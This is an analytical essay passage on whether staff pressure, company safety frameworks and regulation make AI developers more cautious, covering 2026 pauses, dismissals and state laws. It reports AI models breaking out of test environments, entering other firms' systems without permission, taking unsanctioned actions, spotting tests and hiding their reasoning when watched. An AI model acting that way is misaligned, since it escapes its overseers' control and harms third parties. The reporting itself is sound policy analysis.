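Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said they had followed the working norms of the time, and that board members and senior executives knew about their contacts with outside groups. They denied leaking plans for a less monitorable kind of model to the press. They also said that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident, but had told an executive. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR,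 a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, in a post quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI rejected this the next day. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They said that staff debated safety every day, that OpenAI was about to sign contracts with outside assessors, and that it agreed with the three researchers that models must stay monitorable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full note, which does not specify the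 breach.

Without that detail, outsiders can't judge which side is right. Employers often have good reasons for not discussing a dismissal, and the three people dismissed have an incentive to describe their conduct favorably. Whichever side is right, an engineer who can't tell which conversation with METR went too far may avoid all of them. The dismissals could therefore weaken the norm of consulting outsiders even if OpenAI didn't intend this. OpenAI could reduce the damage by explaining more exactly what staff may share.

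### Staff who stay

Most employees with doubts about their work keep their jobs. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers on five continents and interviewed 21. They asked each person what had troubled them instead of supplying a list of concerns. The answers ranged from bugs to whether the person's whole industry should exist, and included military work and surveillance.

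Participants usually recognised problems but hesitated to act because they needed the income or a work visa, or because their company rewarded other things. Even fairly senior engineers often found they lacked the power to fix what worried them. The researchers concluded that ethics training should focus less on spotting problems and more on helping people act together. The participants were volunteers from many sorts of employer, including charities and contractors, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common such doubts are at frontier developers.

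Another 2023 study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* by Ali, Christin and colleagues, looked at people whose job was to bring ethical principles into technology companies' products. These workers described the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan predicted. Their employers had policies, but product teams worked towards launch dates and numerical targets, which rarely reflect ethical improvements. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to persuade anyone. They had little formal authority, so they had to raise objections as individuals, at their own risk, and those from marginalised groups felt that risk most.

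Robinson's account of OpenAI three years later is very similar, even though that company was far more preoccupied with catastrophe. The interviews also help explain the outcome of the Maven protest, since an engineer who worries about a visa can't safely complain alone but can sign a letter alongside thousands of colleagues, as about 4,000 people did.

### Physicists who refused Star Wars money

People in a profession can also refuse to work on a project before it hires anyone. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. They thought the shield would not work and would speed up the arms race. By mid-1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed,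 including 15 Nobel laureates and 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

No survey or petition of AI staff has shown nearly as much support for refusing a particular kind of work. The SDI programme continued despite the pledge, with a budget of roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Most of the money went to defence companies and government weapons laboratories, whose staff had mostly not signed. Plenty of university researchers still applied, and the SDI office had more proposals than it could fund. Many signatories also gave up little by signing, because they had never intended to work on missile defence.

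The pledge may have had more effect as testimony. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, and legislators who doubted the shield could point to thousands of physicists who agreed with them. They could also cite a 1987 report by the American Physical Society, which found that scientists would need at least another decade of research to know whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. In 1993 the Clinton administration dropped the SDI name and turned to more modest defences. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the government had spent about $30 billion, so nobody can say how much difference the pledge made.

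The biologists of the 1970s had far fewer signatures than the physicists, but the NIH adopted their rules and required grant recipients to follow them. The physicists' funder wanted the work done and would pay anyone willing to do it. An AI researcher who refuses to train a frontier model is in the physicists' position, but has the advantage that many of the people in this dispute already work for the developers, whereas the physicists' pledge barely reached the weapons laboratories.

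### If AI does more of the research

That advantage lasts only while the developers need them. Some Google staff think automation has already weakened their position. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that falling headcounts had made it harder to mount a protest like the one against Maven. This belief alone could discourage protest, because an engineer who expects layoffs has good reason not to annoy a manager, whether or not AI could do the job.

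Anthropic has published some of the most specific figures on how much AI can do. In June 2026 it said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate who led the work. The September figure covers work that Claude did under human supervision. The June figure probably overstates how replaceable the engineers are, since a person may spend a day deciding what to build and checking the result while Claude writes every line. Neither figure measures how many people Anthropic could lose before its research slowed down.

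In the earlier example, developers have 900 posts and 1,000 qualified researchers to fill them, so posts stay empty only if more than 100 refuse. If AI took over 26% of the work and developers needed 26% fewer people, they would need 666, and 334 could refuse before any post stayed empty. But developers in a race may prefer to do more research with the same number of people. They would then still want all 900, and refusals would leave as many posts empty as before.

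Automation could also give each remaining employee more power. If 50 researchers direct AI systems that do the work of 1,000, ten resignations could disrupt much of that work, particularly if those ten understand how the systems fit together. Turner's idea of persuading a few stars would then make more sense than a petition. But managers would have only 50 people to keep happy, and could choose them for loyalty and pay them enough to stay.

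Staff would also see less of what their company does. An engineer who reads a summary of 500 safety tests may miss an odd result that they would have noticed when running the test themselves, so a company could lose many of its potential critics without dismissing anyone.

How hard developers try to keep senior staff is one indication of how much they still need them. When Dean resigned in August 2026, Pichai tried to persuade him to stay, according to a note Turner added to his essay. But Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google's next large model was months late at the time and that several top Google researchers had joined competitors, so Pichai had unusual reasons to want Dean to stay.

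## Whether developers keep safety commitments that cost them

Staff who want more caution often start by asking their employer to keep promises it has already made. Most frontier developers make such promises in a safety framework, a published policy that matches safeguards to model capabilities. These promises are very easy to keep while models are too weak to trigger them. By 2026 they had become hard to keep, and developers kept some, rewrote others and announced new ones.

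### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and governments were already pressing for such policies when OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. DeepMind published its policy a few days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, 16 companies promised to have one ready for a third summit in Paris. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published a framework or a draft in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

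Public pressure best explains the later frameworks, because four companies are unlikely to have become convinced independently in the same month. Anthropic more plausibly acted out of conviction, since it moved before most of this pressure existed and its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

Amodei thinks hiring also helped to spread good practices. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes his account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asked each of them to tell the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. The wage experiments would predict this effect, and it gives staff norms some of the credit for spreading the practice. But Amodei is recalling events and defending his own strategy. Mowshowitz also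 worries that candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

The frameworks that spread were also less binding than they looked. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework. Anthropic wrote one for the state in addition to its own, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that a developer could publish one framework to comply with the law and follow a different one internally.

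Anthropic did once keep its policy under pressure. In February 2025 its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests the team decided the model was weaker than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. The episode shows that staff could stop a release by raising the alarm, at least for a week, but not what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and the delay had lasted six months.

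### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original framework promised that the company would pause training or hold back a model if the model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework with one built around published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

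Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it did not think it made sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A reasonable argument for this is that if only Anthropic paused, companies that had made no such promise would take the lead. A promise that a company expects to break is also worse than none, because regulators and staff may rely on it.

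The pledge mattered most when rivals were close, because a developer that is far ahead loses little by pausing and might do so without having promised anything. Amodei has since written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would now oblige it to stop. In June the company proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI but, according to Scientific American, said the other leading developers would have to take part. The software blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of them will never take part. Mark instead concludes from the February revision that competition is preventing safety. He proposes an industry body that could require every developer to test its models before release. The government would supervise it, as it does the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

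The revision is strong evidence for the structure-first account. Probably few developers have had more staff and leaders who worried about catastrophe, and Anthropic gave competition as the reason for the change. Its leaders may still have cared as much about safety, but competition may have changed what they thought it was sensible to promise.

Yet three days later Anthropic kept another costly commitment, when it let the Pentagon's deadline pass without giving up its limits on military use. It lost government customers by refusing, but it could go on building better models. A long pause would have threatened its place among the leading developers, which its strategy for influencing the industry depends on.

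### OpenAI stops after its agents break out

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a two-week break from the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. Rodriguez calls this an expensive decision that AI companies almost never make. She adds that outside testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not judge whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it in early September.

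Later that month another of its models got around security measures and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September it halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to concerns among OpenAI's researchers about unauthorised behaviour.

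The incidents didn't make a pause inevitable, though they are the obvious explanation for it. KTVU also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. During a test in May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the others. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to slowing down, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI's break-in was much larger and better known than Google's. Still, companies that had similar warnings responded differently, so the beliefs of the people in charge may have mattered too.

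Self-interest could explain part of OpenAI's response. A model that can escape its test environment might steal the company's secrets, so even a selfish developer would stop that training run. Lawyers would also advise caution, because a company that carries on as usual after one break-in will struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen the next. Pausing OpenAI's other most capable models went further than stopping the one run, but worried lawyers might still have recommended it.

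Some of OpenAI's leaders had wanted to slow down before the September incident. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September urging extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and a colleague, had already suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. The company still spent the next three years building more capable models as fast as it could, so its leaders' belief in slowing down can't by itself explain why it stopped in 2026. The incidents may have turned that belief into a reason to act.

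The shelved model is the most likely case of influence by staff, since researchers raised the concerns. But Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that the model did worse in safety tests. An agent that ignores the limits of its instructions is a bad product, and customers would have complained even if no researcher had. OpenAI's staff did not gain a general veto, and three days later the company announced the dismissal of the three monitoring researchers.

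OpenAI was still competing with other developers after the September pause. By 22 November it was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and for a stronger, unreleased model.

### The delay that Amodei says no incident forced

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public from February to June 2026, longer than OpenAI's August pause, because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Amodei later said this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. An unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. A company might also hold back such a model for fear of being blamed if criminals used it in attacks.

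In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan that covers AI development as a whole rather than single models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes its steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check daily practice as well as finished models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and ten days later it released Claude Opus 5.5. One of its product managers told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

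Critics read Amodei's essay about the extraordinary power of Anthropic's technology as advertising, because the company was about to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists this among the common readings of the essay but takes Amodei's worries at face value. Anthropic had given up little by publishing the essay at that point, so it was weak evidence for either reading.

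Its sequel on 30 November announced a more expensive measure, a delay of at least six weeks to the start of pre-training for Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Freedom Bunker says that the hold will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow.

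Amodei wrote that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is a better test of belief than OpenAI's pauses, because nothing forced Anthropic to act. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. A company that had fallen behind schedule could make the same claim.

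There is some evidence besides his word. Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, accepts that the schedule probably did change in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company disclosed the delay four weeks before the 24 November press report about staff fears, so the delay was not a response to that report. Staff could still have asked for it privately, and the hold on releases may have come later.

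The prospectus makes the motive less clear, though. The reason Anthropic gave there was to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. Theft would endanger the public, but it would also hand a competitor Anthropic's most valuable property. A company unconcerned about catastrophe might delay for that reason alone. The essay gives a second reason, alignment, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

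"No incident" can also be true only in a narrow sense. By then Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In late July, according to Freedom Bunker, the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 122 test runs. These events may not have determined the date of the delay, but the people who chose that date knew about them.

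### How much the delay costs

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller relative to Anthropic's own speed. METR spent from August to October inside the company and roughly estimated that its models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the doubled pace, Anthropic would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old pace, even if it made none for six weeks. At the bottom of METR's range, it would make 1.15 times as much. In practice, Anthropic can keep improving existing models during the delay.

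The essay also introduced a waiting period, meant to give people time to study a model before its developer uses it to build a successor. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei presents this as an experiment, and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

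How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which it can keep using in the meantime. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by the equivalent of 1.4 days' work, and a 90-day wait by nine. If it would double the pace, the same waits set research back by 14 and 90 days. The rule therefore delays research only slightly now, but would delay it much more as AI took over more of the work, which is when Amodei thinks the rule will be needed and when a company would be most tempted to drop it. Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not mention an outside party checking the 14 days.

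Embedded evaluators could check both promises. Mowshowitz thinks developers have done some good by admitting evaluators but haven't given them full employee-like access, because they also want to protect trade secrets. After METR's visit, for example, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Investors seem not to have minded the delay, but the share price is weak evidence of what caution costs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, compared with $83 in the offering eleven days earlier. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding the company that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy shares. Anyone who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay. The offering had closed by then, which weakens the theory that Amodei wrote the sequel to sell it, though he and his staff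 still own many shares.

### A limit for every developer

OpenAI's leaders responded to the same pressures by asking for limits that would apply to everyone. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they could monitor their models better. He suggested measuring that level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a piece of text).

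If a model gives the correct token a probability of *q*, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses, so a lower number means better predictions. A log-perplexity of *L* corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of *e* to the power −*L*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's measurements, and the probabilities in the middle column follow from that formula:

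| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A newer model began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He warned that AI could bring rapid improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027. Small changes in the score have coincided with large changes in what models can do, which is a reason to agree on a stopping point in advance.

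Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure. It covers only pre-training, and developers also improve models afterwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the progress between them. Two companies' scores also aren't directly comparable, because developers test on different data, and OpenAI's published scores come from a sample of its own code. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that he left open what the monitoring milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it.

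On the same day as Amodei's sequel, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, without giving numbers or dates. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, which could loosen as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor their models, before passing each threshold of capability. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

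These proposals don't commit OpenAI to stop anything yet. Publishing the scores was a small sacrifice, because rivals can now see more clearly where the company stands. It also addresses a problem Altman and Brockman described: OpenAI makes expensive safety decisions without knowing whether others work to comparable standards. A player in an assurance game would have this complaint. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too, but would gain less from publishing its own scores first.

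### Meta, shareholders and competition law

Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown in September, when the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind supported one, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. According to Freedom Bunker, he thought developers should police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. He could cite Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, which ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. His view allows for caution but lets each company decide how much. If Meta kept racing, other developers would have to worry about losing customers to it, and persuading Meta's staff or investors might change nothing because Zuckerberg controls the votes.

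Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and has since had to answer to outside shareholders. In a draft of its prospectus, it said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also said that the returns on its safety spending were uncertain. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

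Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter. Based on Mowshowitz's third-quarter revenue figure of $16.8 billion, that would be at least $13.4 billion. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would keep some of this revenue, because many customers would continue using its existing models. But rivals would keep releasing better models, and open models that anyone can download are only about four months behind.

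Anthropic's public-benefit purpose means it doesn't have to put profit first, and listing its shares may even make some of its promises more reliable. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements, so Anthropic risks a lawsuit if it announces a delay that isn't happening. The same risk could lead its lawyers to prefer vague promises. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. That warning gives it some protection if it does slow down, but doesn't oblige it to.

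The law also restricts what rivals can promise each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. Good intentions rarely excuse such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to hold back a technology can therefore be illegal even if the companies never discuss prices.

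A shared method of testing models would probably be easier to defend legally than a shared limit on how fast to improve them. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his plan as requiring a waiver from antitrust (competition) law. Congress could grant one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already protects companies that take part in certain government-sponsored agreements for national defence. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and auditors, and does not limit the pace of development.

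Without a waiver, a developer can still delay its own models, publish its schedule and watch whether rivals do the same, as long as the companies don't agree to do so. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's scores both fit this approach. It can work in an assurance game if each company sees the others' restraint soon enough to respond. But outsiders would find that restraint hard to see. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles for the arms treaties Amodei takes as a model, but that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

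## Whether changed beliefs reach regulators

Governments can waive competition law and send inspectors who have a right to see inside a data centre, neither of which developers can do for each other. Concern about AI could lead governments to act in three ways. Officials might change their own minds. Voters might reward politicians who act, even politicians with no strong opinion of their own. Or developers might change what they lobby for, so that a governor no longer faces industry opposition when signing a bill.

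It can be hard to tell from outside whether evidence or companies swayed an official, because a governor who signs a safety law will usually say it is a good law either way. But staff at AI companies who want to influence governments need to know which it was. An engineer's testimony could be enough if evidence persuades officials, but if officials mostly listen to companies, staff would do better to change their employer's lobbying.

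### Mayors who learned about reminder letters

The clearest evidence that officials act on what they learn comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters are cheap, and in Peru they had raised compliance by 10%. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

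Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, and attributed the difference to the 38% who attended. Comparing the mayors who came with those who stayed away could have misled them, because younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to come and might have sent letters anyway. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the effect was only about 4 points.

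Pressure from voters doesn't seem to explain the result, because mayors who could not run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could. The municipalities' tax officials also came to think better of the letters, although it was the mayors who had attended.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 local officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. Most then moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter didn't change theirs. On average, the officials did not dismiss results that contradicted what they already believed.

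Knowing what works often did not lead the mayors to act, just as the American cities left most of their tested messages unused. The session led only about one in ten attending mayors to adopt the reminder letters, even though the letters bring in money and no lobby opposes them. A rule that delays AI models, by contrast, would cost large companies a lot, and no randomised trial could test whether it prevents a catastrophe. The mayors also heard about the letters from an organisation they trusted, and a plain recommendation from it might have worked just as well.

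### Judges who took an economics course

Officials' beliefs may also influence contested decisions. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied an economics course that the legal scholar Henry Manne started for American federal judges in 1976. Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid, and their teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the funding. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

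The researchers compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The course often had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so judges who had taken the course should have heard similar cases to those who had not.

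| Decision | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Votes against federal labour and environmental agencies | Up about 16 percentage points |
| Prison sentences for all crimes | Up about 6 points |
| Prison sentences for crimes other than drug offences | Up about 8 points |
| Prison sentences for drug offences | Up about 4 points, which could be chance |
| Length of sentences | About 20% longer |

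The smaller effect for drug offences suggests that judges absorbed the course's specific ideas rather than just becoming stricter. Friedman used his lectures to argue for legalising drugs, while economists of his school generally favoured harsh penalties to deter crime.

The result on agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to shift in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because they were already changing their minds. This early shift does not appear in other versions, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out that judges chose to attend for this reason. They also measured only the first few years after the course.

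Federal judges serve for life, so they did not have to win elections or please a boss. If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is therefore a change in belief. Agency officials have much less freedom, because their superiors can overrule them and Congress can cut their budgets.

The study is partly discouraging for people who want to spread safety norms. Companies that paid for the course wanted looser regulation, and judges who took it ruled against regulators more often. One regular instructor recalled that the organisers limited liberal economists to topics where the organisers thought they could do little harm. Campaigners for AI safety could run a similar course, but so could AI developers, who could afford a larger one.

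### Regulators who come to think like the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Economists usually explain it by self-interest; for example, an official may want a job in the industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) adds that officials may sincerely come to share the industry's outlook. He thinks they are more inclined to believe people who seem to belong to their own group, people they look up to and people they know socially.

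Kwak describes a 2010 meeting at a large financial company with visiting staff from the new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to a man from the agency that regulated the bank, mistaking him for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency seem much less likely to make that mistake. People who want to protect the environment apply to work there, whereas before 2010 few people became bank regulators to protect customers. Kwak's theory therefore allows for some industries failing to win over their regulators, and it gives safety-minded people a reason to take jobs in the agencies that will regulate AI.

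The theory of cultural capture is very difficult to test. Banks had respectable arguments for deregulation, and an official who agreed with them may have been persuaded by the arguments rather than by the people making them. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) accepted that he could not isolate the effect, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes.

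For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 about industry capture of AI policy. They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had.

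In 15 of the interviews, people said companies influenced which problems officials thought about, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews and status in seven. One person said executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that anyone who really built AI would know not to fear it. Another thought some politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

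None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed said that AI regulators identified with the industry the way bank regulators had, which may be because the United States had hardly any AI regulators yet. The interviewees saw a list of possible kinds of influence before they answered, and this may have prompted some of their answers. More recent researchers have been more alarmed. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call AI companies' influence over the rule of law a growing threat.

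Cultural capture fits poorly with a strict structure-first account, because it relies on officials acting on what they believe. It also works through ordinary contact with officials, which developers' staff have too. An official who needs a safety test explained will often have to ask an engineer who runs such tests. If that engineer thinks the test is inadequate, the official may come away more worried than the company would like.

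### From California's veto to three state laws

American states have since tried to regulate frontier developers, and their laws are a test of whose views influence officials. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and let outside auditors check their compliance. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

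More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic had asked for changes, got some of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that California's SB 1047 regulated AI models by their size rather than by how people used them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also quotes his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

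Demanding better evidence before regulating AI is a problem because developers hold much of that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance about AI is a reason to regulate how developers work, for instance by making them document their tests, even if it is too early to decide what they may build. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also asked governments to wait for better evidence.

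Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't let the state block a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

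New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the sponsors agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

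Some interviewees told Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that companies' voluntary safety policies might set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later made publishing such policies a legal duty. A rule like this stops a developer from quietly dropping its policy, but it lets the developer decide most of what the policy requires.

### What staff can claim credit for

Staff testimony has its best claim to the whistleblower protections in SB 53. In June 2024, the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind who complained about confidentiality agreements had published their letter under the title "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It made four requests of developers, and California's law grants some of what they wanted:

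| Request in the letter | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Bans contracts that stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic danger to the authorities, but not every ban on criticism |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous channel inside the company, with regular reports to its directors |
| A culture of open criticism | No equivalent duty |
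| No retaliation against staff who go public after other channels fail | Protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press |

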